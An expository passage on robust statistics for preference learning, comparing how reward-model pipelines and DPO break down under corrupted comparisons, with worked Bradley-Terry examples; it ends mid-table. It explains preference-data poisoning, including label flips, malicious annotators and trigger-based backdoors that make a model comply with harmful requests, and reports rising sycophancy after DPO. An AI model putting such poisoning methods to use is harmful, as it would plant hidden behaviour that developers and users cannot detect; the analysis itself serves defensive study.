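# Breakdown points of preference learning with and without a separate reward model

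## What are the two pipelines, and how can bad comparisons enter them?

In preference learning, developers train a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. This stage usually follows supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. Each judgement is recorded as a comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking the response the annotator preferred. Developers use comparisons in two main ways. The reward-model pipeline fits a separate model that scores responses, then trains the language model to write high-scoring ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate model and fits the language model to the comparisons in one supervised step.

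Some comparisons are wrong because annotators get tired or misread the instructions, and occasionally an annotator may have a reason to lie. In robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with partly corrupted data, researchers ask how much of the data can be bad before an estimate becomes worthless. The same question applies to both ways of training.

Experiments seem to show that DPO is more vulnerable to bad comparisons than a pipeline with a reward model. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues elicited harmful behaviour from DPO-trained models by corrupting only 0.5% of the comparisons, compared with at least 4% for a pipeline with a reward model. This eightfold difference is odd, because DPO's training loss follows from the reward-model pipeline by a few lines of algebra, and the two have the same solution under ideal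 conditions. Either the algebra leaves out something that matters in practice, or the two percentages do not measure the same thing, or both.

### From comparisons to a reward

Both methods rest on a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score, the reward r(x, y). The chance that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

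P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which here is the probability that a label favours the response with the higher reward. That probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when they differ by 1, and 95% when they differ by 3. The model therefore already allows for some disagreement, because even at a gap of 3, about one in twenty honest labels will favour the worse response. Contamination means labels that do not come from this process.

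To fit a reward model, developers minimise the log loss over the dataset, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one:

L(r) = − Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

This loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* A comparison also gets more weight in the fit the worse the current model predicts its label. If the model gives the preferred response a reward 4 higher than the other response, the comparison has a weight of about 0.02. If the label is swapped, the weight rises to 0.98, so a wrong label on an obvious pair has about 55 times the weight of the right one.

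Pukdee and colleagues also prove that when no set of rewards can reproduce the data, the fitted model is the Bradley-Terry model closest to the observed preference probabilities, with more weight on pairs that are compared more often. Corrupted data often fall into this case. The loss does not distinguish honest comparisons from planted ones, so the fitted model is the best compromise between them.

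### From a reward to a policy, and from there to DPO

A reward model only grades. The second stage of the pipeline trains the policy, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses. The aim is a high reward without straying too far from the reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before preference training:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation is over prompts and the responses that the policy generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over those responses, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. In practice, developers usually optimize this objective with reinforcement learning,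 classically with the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

For a fixed reward the objective has an exact solution. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the post-training of the open Olmo models, derives it line by line in a 2026 course (Lambert's *Lecture 6* covers DPO). Write the objective as one average, E[r − β log(π/π_ref)], and move the reward inside the logarithm. The result is −β times the average of log(π / (π_ref · e^(r/β))). That denominator is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Dividing it by its sum over all possible responses, Z(x), makes it a proper probability distribution. The average then equals the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution, less log Z(x), which the policy cannot affect.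 A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

A small β makes the policy very sensitive to the reward. If the reference policy assigns equal probability to two responses whose rewards differ by one unit, then at β = 1 the optimal policy favours the higher-reward response by odds of about 2.7 to 1. At β = 0.1, which Pathmanathan and colleagues used in most of their experiments, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. A small error in the reward can therefore become a large error in the policy, although real training may stop well short of this optimum.

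Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found a way around it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They solved the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the term β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is the Bradley-Terry model with the policy in the reward model's place. Its log loss is the DPO loss:

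L_DPO(π) = − Σ log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is DPO's implicit reward. It is positive if training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference policy, and negative if less likely. Training uses only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to responses already in the dataset, so it runs without generating or scoring any text.

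β keeps its meaning in DPO, though it works through a different channel. Lambert describes DPO's final distance from the reference policy as static: the dataset and the chosen β fix it between them. A reinforcement learning run applies the penalty to each fresh sample, and some runs adjust its strength along the way. The run also trains the policy on responses that no annotator ever saw, with the reward model filling in the judgement. DPO gets its labels only for the responses in the dataset.

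### Which methods have a reward model, and who uses them

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, call the two families indirect and direct. For contamination, it is better to separate them by whether a fitted reward model stands between the comparisons and the policy than by whether they use reinforcement learning. The indirect family then includes PPO and any other reinforcement learning algorithm that takes its reward from a fitted model. It also includes best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N responses and the reward model is used to select one, either to show the user or to train on. Even DPO is indirect when a reward model supplies the labels, because although the loss is unchanged, a corrupted human comparison can affect the policy only through those labels.

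Recipes that mix the two pipelines are common. According to Lambert and Timbers (2026) in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Meta's Llama 3 (2024) went through six rounds in which a reward model filtered sampled responses for supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO. It used no online reinforcement learning. If the same comparisons are used for both the reward model and the DPO step, a bad comparison can enter training through both. According to Lambert, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 (December 2025) combined DPO with a related offline loss on data that a generative reward model had scored.

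Leading recipes no longer centre on either pipeline in its plain form. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a conversation from June 2026, Timbers said that DPO had begun to disappear from the leading recipes and that preferences now mostly enter during the reinforcement learning stage, as a reward model or in some other form. Lambert added that reward models are no longer the main target of that stage either. Much of the work now uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs a test suite without any comparison. Both men relied on published reports, mostly of open models, so their account of closed laboratories is partly guesswork.

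Some developers still use DPO for models behind the frontier. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes fully open reasoning models trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and reports gains at each stage. Lambert lists SmolLM 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 as other 2025 models trained with DPO, and describes the method as a way to get a solid model but not the best one.

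The labels have also changed, and Lambert notes that most modern DPO learns from preferences supplied by a strong model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's DPO data contains 125,000 pairs labelled by a heuristic, 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The heuristic, known as delta learning, pairs a response from a stronger model with one from a much weaker model and marks the stronger model's as preferred. Nobody can bribe this rule, but its errors are all biased in the same direction. Although no adversary had tampered with the data, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO. The heuristic pairs alone raised the rate more than the GPT-judged pairs alone.

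### How bad comparisons get in

The usual measure is the contamination rate, the share of comparisons that are corrupted. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) model the contaminated data as a mixture in which a share 1 − ε of comparisons comes from the clean distribution and a share ε has swapped labels. They require ε to be below one half, because above that most labels would be flipped. They study bad labels but not bad responses, such as irrelevant or incoherent text, because earlier work had proved ordinary DPO robust to that kind of noise.

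Random flips are the mildest case. Each label is swapped with some probability, regardless of what the comparison contains, and the prompt and responses stay the same. Carelessness is the obvious source, but some flips are deliberate. In randomised response, a privacy technique that Zhou and colleagues include in their analysis, software reverses each label with a known probability so that nobody reading the dataset can be sure what a given person chose. At a privacy parameter of 1, it reverses about 27% of the labels. Honest errors are probably less evenly spread, because people make more mistakes when two responses are close. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates this pattern for a related label, which records which of two comparisons shows the stronger preference. It flips mainly the near ties and treats this as the more realistic noise model. Errors on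 near ties should do less damage, since those labels were already close to random.

An adversary who flips labels on purpose can choose which ones. Zhou and colleagues use the strong version of this threat from robust statistics, in which the adversary inspects the whole dataset and then sets up to a share α of the labels, leaving the text unchanged. An insider at an annotation contractor who could access the finished data before delivery would fit this description fairly well. An ordinary annotator sees only one batch, so theorems about the strong adversary are best read as worst cases. The attacks that Pathmanathan and colleagues found most efficient assume even more access, because the attacker chooses targets using a model already trained on the clean data.

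Injection adds new comparisons, and attackers differ in how much of each comparison they can write. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, describe a malicious annotator who writes the prompts and labels the better of two responses, but the developer's model writes the responses. Someone who contributes to a public preference dataset can also write the responses, and can make both far more extreme than any model would produce. *Direct Preference Optimization* notes that developers like to reuse such datasets instead of collecting their own. Rando and Tramèr add that a company that automatically trains on feedback from its chat product is taking labels from millions of people it has no reason to trust.

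A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the prompt contains a particular string, called the trigger. The poisoned comparisons contain the trigger and have the harmful response marked as preferred, while the rest of the data stay clean. The attacker therefore needs some control over prompts as well as labels, which is why Pathmanathan and colleagues consider backdoors less practical than plain label flips. Rando and Tramèr's annotator has that control because they base their setup on Anthropic's 2022 procedure, which let one person both write the prompt and rank the responses. They suggest that splitting the two jobs would make the data safer. Ordinary evaluation is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, since the model behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent. Developers also cannot simply delete comparisons with harmful prompts, because safety data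 are supposed to contain them.

The experiments don't separate these categories cleanly. Both teams simulated backdoors by editing existing entries in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public dataset, adding a trigger and swapping the label, so the dataset stayed the same size. That part has 42,537 comparisons, so a rate of 0.5% is about 212 comparisons and 5% is about 2,100. One determined annotator could produce 212 with a modest amount of work, but 2,100 would take rather a lot.

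### How noisy the data are already

Anthropic's dataset also has the worst reputation for ordinary noise. Fujisawa and colleagues cite earlier reports that over 25% of its feedback is inconsistent, and they say preference datasets in general may contain more than 20% noise. They also estimated the share of flipped labels in Anthropic's dataset at about 25%, using their own method, which needs no clean data.

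The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method can underestimate. On a sentiment task where the team had deliberately flipped 40% of the labels, its default setting estimated 24%, and other settings gave estimates from 25% to 44%. On a cleaned-up version of the Anthropic data, also with deliberately flipped labels, its estimates were close to the truth. A quarter is therefore a reasonable working figure for this dataset, but the real one could be higher. The team also read the comparisons their method had rejected and found many in which a model should have refused the request but both responses supplied the information. It is hard to say what the correct label would be for those comparisons.

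Other data give lower numbers, with very wide ranges. *Whose Gold?* (2026) uses MultiPref, which contains 10,461 comparisons that crowdworkers and screened experts each labelled twice. The two groups disagreed on 9.2% of the items in the main analysis, which the paper presents as a floor because that analysis leans towards easier items. Under other counting conventions, the share ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%. This makes it a poor measure of how often the groups disagree, but it does rule out nearly perfect labels.

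Removing a few bad annotators would probably not solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistent each annotator was within a theme in the PluriHarms dataset. Most did better than chance, and inconsistency varied continuously across annotators, with no separate cluster of bad ones. Some of what looks like error may also not be error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for slips and unclear instructions, and counts disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience as signal worth keeping. An estimate based on disagreement alone mixes the two, so it probably overstates how many labels are wrong.

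Even so, 2.5%, the lowest of these figures, is five times the share that Pathmanathan and colleagues needed for their attack on DPO. Yet developers have trained usable models on the Anthropic data for years, even though perhaps a quarter of its labels are wrong. Whether training fails must therefore depend on which comparisons are bad and whether their errors cancel or all push in one direction, as well as on the contamination rate.

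## What do breakdown point, influence function and gross-error sensitivity measure?

A fitted reward model and a DPO-trained policy are both estimates, because each is a set of neural network weights that a fixed rule computes from a dataset. Robust statistics has two main ways to describe how such a rule responds to bad data. The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can make the estimate worthless, and the influence function describes the damage that a very small share can do.

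### One wild value

Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, start with five measurements of the same length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. Their mean is 6.29, and their median, the middle value after sorting, is 6.28. If a misplaced decimal point turns the fourth measurement into 63.1, the mean jumps to 17.65, far from all five values, while the median stays at 6.28. With 631 instead, the mean would be about 131 and the median would still be 6.28.

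Finding and deleting the wild value can fail because that value distorts the estimates used to find it, a problem statisticians call masking. A common rule flags any value more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. Here the wild value pulls the mean towards itself and raises the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41, so it lies only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean and is not flagged. When Rousseeuw and Hubert use the median and a median-based measure of spread instead, its score rises from 1.79 to 1,277.5. Masking is a reason to be wary of using a model fitted to corrupted comparisons to decide which comparisons are corrupt.

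### How much bad data it takes

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 thesis, and David Donoho and Peter Huber published the version for finite samples in 1983. For an estimator T and a dataset x with n entries, it is

BP(T, x) = (1/n) · min{k : sup |T(x′) − T(x)| = ∞}

where x′ ranges over every dataset that differs from x in at most k entries. In words, it is the smallest share of the data that an adversary must replace to move the estimate as far as they like.

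Replacing a single value can move the mean arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is 1/n, which is practically zero in a large dataset. For the median of the five lengths, the most damaging single change is to replace 6.25 with a huge value, which moves the median to 6.31. A second such change moves it to 6.34, and a third makes the median itself one of the bad values, which can be arbitrarily large. The median's breakdown point is therefore 3/5 here, and it approaches one half as the sample grows.

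This formula applies to replaced data, including label flips, which are a restricted form of replacement. For injected data, *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (Lecué and Lerasle, 2017) gives a version in which the adversary adds m points to n clean ones, so the contamination rate is m/(n + m). The mean then breaks down at 1/(n + 1) and the median at one half.

Statisticians also count it as breakdown when a measure of spread falls to zero, because the measure is then useless. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give a sample of eleven values, five of them equal to 1.3, and measure its spread by the median distance from the median. Changing one more value to 1.3 makes six of the eleven identical, so the measured spread drops to zero. The breakdown point is 1/11 for this sample but 5/11 for eleven values that are all different, so it can depend on the dataset as well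 as the method.

### What a tiny amount of bad data can do

The influence function describes the opposite extreme, where the contamination rate ε is close to zero. Let F be the clean distribution and δ_x a distribution that always produces the value x. Then

IF(x; T, F) = lim (ε → 0) [T((1 − ε)F + εδ_x) − T(F)] / ε

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, describes the influence function as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. If the clean data have mean μ and a fraction ε of them is replaced by the value x, the mean becomes (1 − ε)μ + εx. This is a shift of ε(x − μ), so the influence function of the mean is x − μ, which grows without limit as x moves away from μ. The influence function of the median depends only on which side of the median x falls. It is ±1/(2f(m)), where f(m) is the density of the clean data at their median m. For a standard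 normal distribution, that is about ±1.25.

The gross-error sensitivity, written γ\*, is the largest size of the influence function over all possible bad points:

γ\* = sup |IF(x; T, F)|, over all x

The gross-error sensitivity γ\* is infinite for the mean and 1.25 for the median of a standard normal distribution. Multiplying γ\* by the contamination rate approximates the worst-case shift in the estimate, so 1% of bad data can shift that median by about 0.0125 standard deviations. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) makes the link more general, stating that a bounded influence function means a bounded approximate bias when the data are close to the assumed model.

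Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalls that he introduced the breakdown point partly to judge how far from the clean distribution the linear approximation stays useful. The simplest guide was the distance at which the estimate goes to infinity. His rule of thumb is that the approximation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it.

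The median of a standard normal distribution is a good test case. An adversary does the most damage by putting all the bad data far out on one side. The contaminated median m then satisfies (1 − ε)Φ(m) = 1/2, where Φ(m) is the share of clean data below m.

| Contamination rate | Shift predicted from γ\* | Actual worst shift |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 12.5% | 0.157 | 0.180 |
| 25% | 0.313 | 0.431 |
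| 40% | 0.501 | 0.967 |
| 49% | 0.614 | 2.06 |
| 50% | 0.627 | unlimited |

At 12.5%, a quarter of the breakdown point, the prediction is 13% too low, so the rule is slightly too permissive here. At 49% the prediction is badly wrong, although the median has not formally broken down.

### How the loss function sets the pull of each point

Most of the estimators in this subject are M-estimators, which minimise a total loss. For a single central value θ, the total is Σ ρ(xᵢ − θ), where ρ is the loss for one data point. Write ψ for the derivative of ρ. At a minimum the derivatives cancel:

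Σ ψ(xᵢ − θ) = 0

ψ(t) measures how strongly a data point at distance t pulls on the estimate. The influence function is proportional to ψ, so a graph of ψ shows how much an outlier can distort the estimate.

With squared loss, ψ(t) = t, so the pull grows with distance, and the estimate is the mean. With absolute loss, every point pulls with the same strength at any distance, and the estimate is the median. With Huber's function, the pull grows up to a distance c and stays constant after that. With John Tukey's bisquare function, the pull also grows at first, but then falls to zero at distance c and stays there. Statisticians call a ψ of this shape redescending, and some of the robust losses proposed for preference data have a redescending ψ.

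| Estimator | ψ(t) | Clean lengths | 63.1 for 6.31 | 631 for 6.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | t | 6.290 | 17.648 | 131.228 |
| Median | ±1 | 6.280 | 6.280 | 6.280 |
| Huber, c = 0.05 | t, capped at ±c | 6.290 | 6.298 | 6.298 |
| Bisquare, c = 0.2 | t(1 − (t/c)²)² up to c, then 0 | 6.289 | 6.283 | 6.283 |

The outlier moves the Huber estimate by less than 0.01, however extreme it is. The bisquare estimate is the same as it would be from the other four measurements alone. But the bisquare loss is not convex, so the equation has other solutions. One of them is 63.1, where the outlier has zero residual and the other four measurements are too far away to affect the estimate. The result therefore depends on where the search starts, and Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend starting from the median.

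An estimator of a single central value tends to have a high breakdown point when ψ is bounded. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that the breakdown point is one half if ρ is symmetric and ψ is bounded and never decreases. For a redescending ψ, the breakdown point is also one half if ρ grows without limit, but it is typically slightly lower if ρ levels off, as the bisquare loss does.

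### Bounded influence with a low breakdown point

Outside that simple case, an estimator can have a finite gross-error sensitivity but a low breakdown point. A mean computed after discarding the largest 5% and the smallest 5% of the values has a bounded influence function, because the trimming removes a tiny share of wild values. Once slightly more than 5% of the data are wild and on the same side, some of them remain after trimming and can move the mean arbitrarily far. The gross-error sensitivity does not reflect this, since it describes only what happens near zero contamination.

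An estimator with bounded influence can still have a low breakdown point, and more dimensions can make this worse. *A method for sparse and robust independent component analysis* (2025) cites the known result that M-estimators of the spread of p-dimensional data have a breakdown point of at most 1/(p + 1). With 99 dimensions the limit is 1%, even for those with bounded influence. This limit doesn't automatically apply to preference models, but it is a reason not to trust intuitions from one dimension.

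In regression, which predicts y from inputs x, a bounded ψ does not guarantee bounded influence. Each data point pulls on the fit with strength x · ψ(residual), where the residual is the gap between y and its prediction. Bounding ψ therefore limits the effect of an extreme y but not of an extreme x. Lecué and Lerasle write that such methods "fail totally when even one" input has a gross error, and *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) puts the breakdown point at 1/n for regression M-estimators with a convex loss.

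The extra pull of an unusual x is called leverage. Rousseeuw and Hubert show it with 47 stars from one cluster, plotting light intensity against surface temperature. Most of the stars lie along a rising band, but four giant stars, under 9% of the data, tilt the least-squares line so far that it slopes downwards. The giants end up with residuals no larger than those of some ordinary stars, so a search for large residuals would miss them. They are correct observations, but from a different population. In preference learning, x is the difference between the features of the two responses, which an attacker can choose by writing the responses but not by only flipping labels.

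### Why an unbreakable estimate can be worthless

The median's breakdown point of one half is the highest that any reasonable measure of location can reach. This limit follows from a symmetry called equivariance, which means that if every measurement rises by 10, the estimate of the centre should also rise by 10.

Suppose an adversary adds a large number λ to half of the data. Subtracting λ from every entry of the result restores the altered half and shifts the other half down by λ, so this second dataset also differs from the original in only half of its entries. By equivariance, the estimates for the two altered datasets differ by exactly λ. At least one of them must therefore be λ/2 or more away from the original estimate, and the adversary can make λ as large as it likes.

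Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, argue that breakdown points are useful for comparing estimators only within a class that respects such symmetries. Without that restriction, it is easy to reach a breakdown point of 1. An estimator that always returns 7 does so because no data can move it. A subtler example is ordinary least squares clipped to the range from −n to n, where n is the sample size. As the sample grows, the clipping stops mattering and the estimate converges to the truth. Its breakdown point is 1 because the estimate is bounded for any given sample size, even though a single bad point among 1,000 can push it to 1,000.

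Both the reward model and DPO use a logistic loss, so the relevant case is logistic regression. Its natural symmetries are swapping the two labels, which should reverse the sign of the coefficients θ, and rescaling or shifting the inputs. An estimator that always returns θ = 0 is equivariant, because each of these transformations leaves zero unchanged. Its breakdown point is 1, so requiring equivariance does not rule out this trivial estimator, although it does rule out trivial estimators of location.

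Davies and Gather also construct a more sensible alternative, which penalizes large predictions. With k inputs and n data points, its breakdown point is 1 − k/n, or 99% for 10 inputs and 1,000 data points. But it respects the label symmetry, so if an adversary flips every label, it returns exactly −θ. A reward model that behaved this way would rank every pair the wrong way round without having broken down under the formal definition.

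Hampel's comment is one of several on the paper that the journal printed under the title *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups"*. Hampel writes that his definition did not include equivariance and that he would sometimes give it up in practice. Xuming He (2005) is suspicious of any claimed breakdown point of 1, and suggests that a classification rule has broken down once it is no better than a random guess. Genton and Lucas (2005) go further and count an estimator as broken down when it no longer carries information about the clean data, even if its value ends up in the middle of its possible range.

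Davies and Gather disagree in their *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups"* (2005), where they tie breakdown to the size of the error. Their example is German insurers, who must use life expectancies fixed by law. If the law set 75 for every man, the number would carry no information about any dataset, but insurers could tolerate it. A fixed value of 65 would ruin them, because it is much further from how long men actually live.

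In preference learning, the reference policy plays the role of θ = 0. It is the best policy if every reward is zero, and a very large penalty β has the same effect. Corrupted data cannot change a policy that never leaves the reference, but such a policy has learned nothing from the comparisons. It is already broken by Genton and Lucas's standard, but it may be tolerable by Davies and Gather's, since the reference policy is often a decent assistant. Under either standard, a high breakdown point means little unless the developer also reports what the method learns from clean data, because a method can look robust when it barely learns anything.

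### Breakdown measured by accuracy and by behaviour

Lecué and Lerasle deal with this problem by building accuracy into the definition. They fix an error level R and a small failure probability δ. Their breakdown number is, in effect,

K = max{k : error ≤ R with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever k points an adversary adds}

with the guarantee holding for every clean distribution in a chosen class. (Their printed formula has a minimum, but only a maximum fits the way they use it.) One more bad point than K can destroy the stated accuracy. A constant estimator gets no credit, because for a demanding R it already misses the target on clean data.

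Under this definition, the percentage of bad data an estimator tolerates can also fall as the dataset grows. Lecué and Lerasle propose an estimator that splits the data into blocks and takes medians of the block averages. When it estimates d coefficients from data with noise variance σ², its breakdown number at the best achievable accuracy is of order σ²d, regardless of the size of the dataset. With 100 coefficients and a variance of 1, that is about 100 bad points, or 1% of a dataset of 10,000 but 0.01% of a million. The percentage falls because more data improves the best achievable accuracy, and a smaller share of bad points is then enough to keep the estimator from reaching it. Beyond the breakdown number, the error grows in proportion to the contamination rate, so accuracy declines gradually.

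*The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) keeps the older definition but replaces infinity with a chosen distance η. For the median of the five lengths, it takes one bad value to move the estimate by 0.03 and two to move it by 0.06. The paper also extends the idea to statistical tests, counting how many observations an adversary must change to reverse the decision.

A language model needs the same treatment, because nobody minds how far its weights have moved if its behaviour is acceptable. Take a training procedure A, a dataset D of n comparisons, one type of corruption, and a behavioural test with a fixed pass mark. The test might be that the model complies with fewer than 5% of a set of harmful requests. The policy-level breakdown point is then

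BP_policy = (1/n) · min{k ≥ 0 : A(D′) fails the test for some D′ with at most k corrupted comparisons}

For injection, the denominator is n + k. Since training involves chance, a careful definition would also include a threshold for how often the trained policy must fail.

What the breakdown point means depends on the test. A policy frozen at the reference passes any safety test that the reference passes, so no amount of corruption breaks it. If the test also requires the policy to beat the reference in, say, 60% of head-to-head comparisons, the frozen policy fails even without corruption, so its breakdown point is 0. For the same reason, a comparison between two pipelines is hard to interpret if one has moved much further from the reference than the other.

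A high breakdown point for the reward model does not establish that the policy has one. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups"*, Tyler (2005) makes a parallel point about principal components, which are the main directions in which data vary and are computed from a covariance matrix. Even if the covariance estimate has a high breakdown point, we can't conclude anything about the components until someone has defined breakdown for them and shown how the two are related. The step from reward to policy needs at least as much care, because a small β magnifies any error in the reward.

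The test has to use clean data. Werner (2024), in *Robust Statistics meets elicitability*, simulated a regression in which 5% of the errors in both the training and test data came from a distribution with extreme values. The least-squares fit did about as well as the true coefficients by average squared error on the full test data, but the true coefficients did better on the clean part. Held-out comparisons from a poisoned dataset could mislead a developer in the same way.

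Finally, the definition takes a minimum over every possible attack, but experimenters can try only a few. Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024), in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, measured breakdown in neural networks that estimate the parameters of psychological models. They replaced more and more observations with copies of one extreme value and checked when the average estimate left an acceptable range. They call the result an approximate breakdown point because they tried only this form of contamination. Poisoning experiments on language models have the same limitation. An attack that succeeds by corrupting 4% of the comparisons shows that the policy-level breakdown point is at most 4%, but if that attack fails at 3%, a better one might still succeed.

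## How many bad comparisons does it take to break a Bradley-Terry fit?

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe the Bradley-Terry model as a form of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from numerical inputs. To see why, write the reward as a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers describing the prompt and the response (in a language model, usually the activations of the last layer), and θ holds the weights. Only the feature difference z = φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l) between the preferred and the rejected response affects the fit, and the observed label has probability σ(θ · z). At the best fit, the pulls of all the comparisons cancel:

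Σ zᵢ · (1 − σ(θ · zᵢ)) = 0

The factor in brackets is the probability that the fit gives to the opposite label, so it never exceeds 1. The leverage comes from the feature difference z, which has no built-in limit.

A Bradley-Terry fit can explode, with rewards growing to infinity, or implode, with rewards shrinking to zero so that the model gives both responses in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred. The ranking can also reverse while the rewards stay finite, so that the model ranks higher the response that most of the honest annotators rejected.

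### Flipped labels

Suppose the model has a single feature, whose value is 1 higher for response A than for response B, and A wins 75 of 100 comparisons. The feature's weight θ is then the reward gap between A and B. The best fit makes A's predicted share of wins equal its observed share, so the gap is ln(75/25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

| Corruption | Wins for A and B | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 and 25 | 1.10 |
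| 1 win for A flipped | 74 and 26 | 1.05 |
| 10 wins for A flipped | 65 and 35 | 0.62 |
| 25 wins for A flipped | 50 and 50 | 0 |
| 26 wins for A flipped | 49 and 51 | −0.04 |
| 25 wins for B flipped | 100 and 0 | infinite |

An adversary therefore needs to flip 26 labels to reverse this ranking. The last row shows an explosion. If A has a perfect record, a larger gap always predicts the labels better, so no finite gap is best. That failure takes 25 flips but leaves the ranking correct. A developer would mind the reversal far more, but only the explosion counts as breakdown under the classical definition.

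Random flips do less damage because some of them turn B's wins into wins for A. If software flips each label with probability ε, A's expected share of wins is 0.75 − 0.5ε. The score gap falls to about 0.51 at a flip rate of 25% and about 0.20 at 40%, and reaches zero only at 50%. With just 100 comparisons, chance can reverse the ranking at a lower rate (about one time in eight at 40%), but the threshold approaches 50% as the number of comparisons grows.

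An adversary who can only add comparisons needs more of them than one who can flip existing ones, because each added win for B narrows A's lead by one, while each flip narrows it by two. A tie takes 50 additions and a reversal takes 51. The 51 additions make up 34% of the enlarged dataset, compared with 26% for flips.

### Local and whole-dataset rates

If the same 100 comparisons are part of a dataset of 20,000, and the other 19,900 concern unrelated features, reversing the ranking still takes 26 flips, but these are now only 0.13% of the data. With a million unrelated comparisons, they would be 0.0026%. The percentage falls because the dataset is larger, but the ranking is no easier to reverse.

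The 100 comparisons need not involve the same two responses. They could come from 100 different prompts on which one response refuses a dangerous request and the other complies, if the model represents that difference with one feature. The outcome depends on the local contamination rate, which is the share of bad labels among the comparisons that bear on the behaviour. Here it is 26%, regardless of the size of the dataset. If an adversary scattered 26 flips at random over the 20,000 comparisons, an average of 0.13 would land in this group.

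In a backdoor attack, the local poisoning rate is 100% from the first poisoned comparison, because no honest prompt contains the trigger. Honest comparisons weaken the attack only to the extent that the model treats a prompt with the trigger like the same prompt without it.

The number of bad comparisons needed also depends on the size of the gap between scores. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested Bradley-Terry fits on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose between answers from two language models. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, changed which model came first. In those two votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The fit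 had predicted near-certain wins for GPT-4, so each loss pulled on the scores almost as strongly as a single vote can.

Random deletion had far less effect. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random, the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 runs. On MT-bench, a smaller set of carefully designed questions, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 expert votes to change the leader. The small percentage in the Arena result is less alarming than it looks, because the top two models were nearly tied and swapping them does little harm. Reversing a safety-relevant preference would take many more bad labels if the gap between the two options were wide.

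### One comparison with high leverage

An adversary who can write the responses can also create leverage. For example, they could add one wrong comparison to the original 100, in which the feature that helps A is much stronger than usual in one response but the label favours the other.

| Feature difference of the added comparison | Fitted reward gap between A and B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.62 |
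| 25 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.011 |
| 1,000 | −0.004 |

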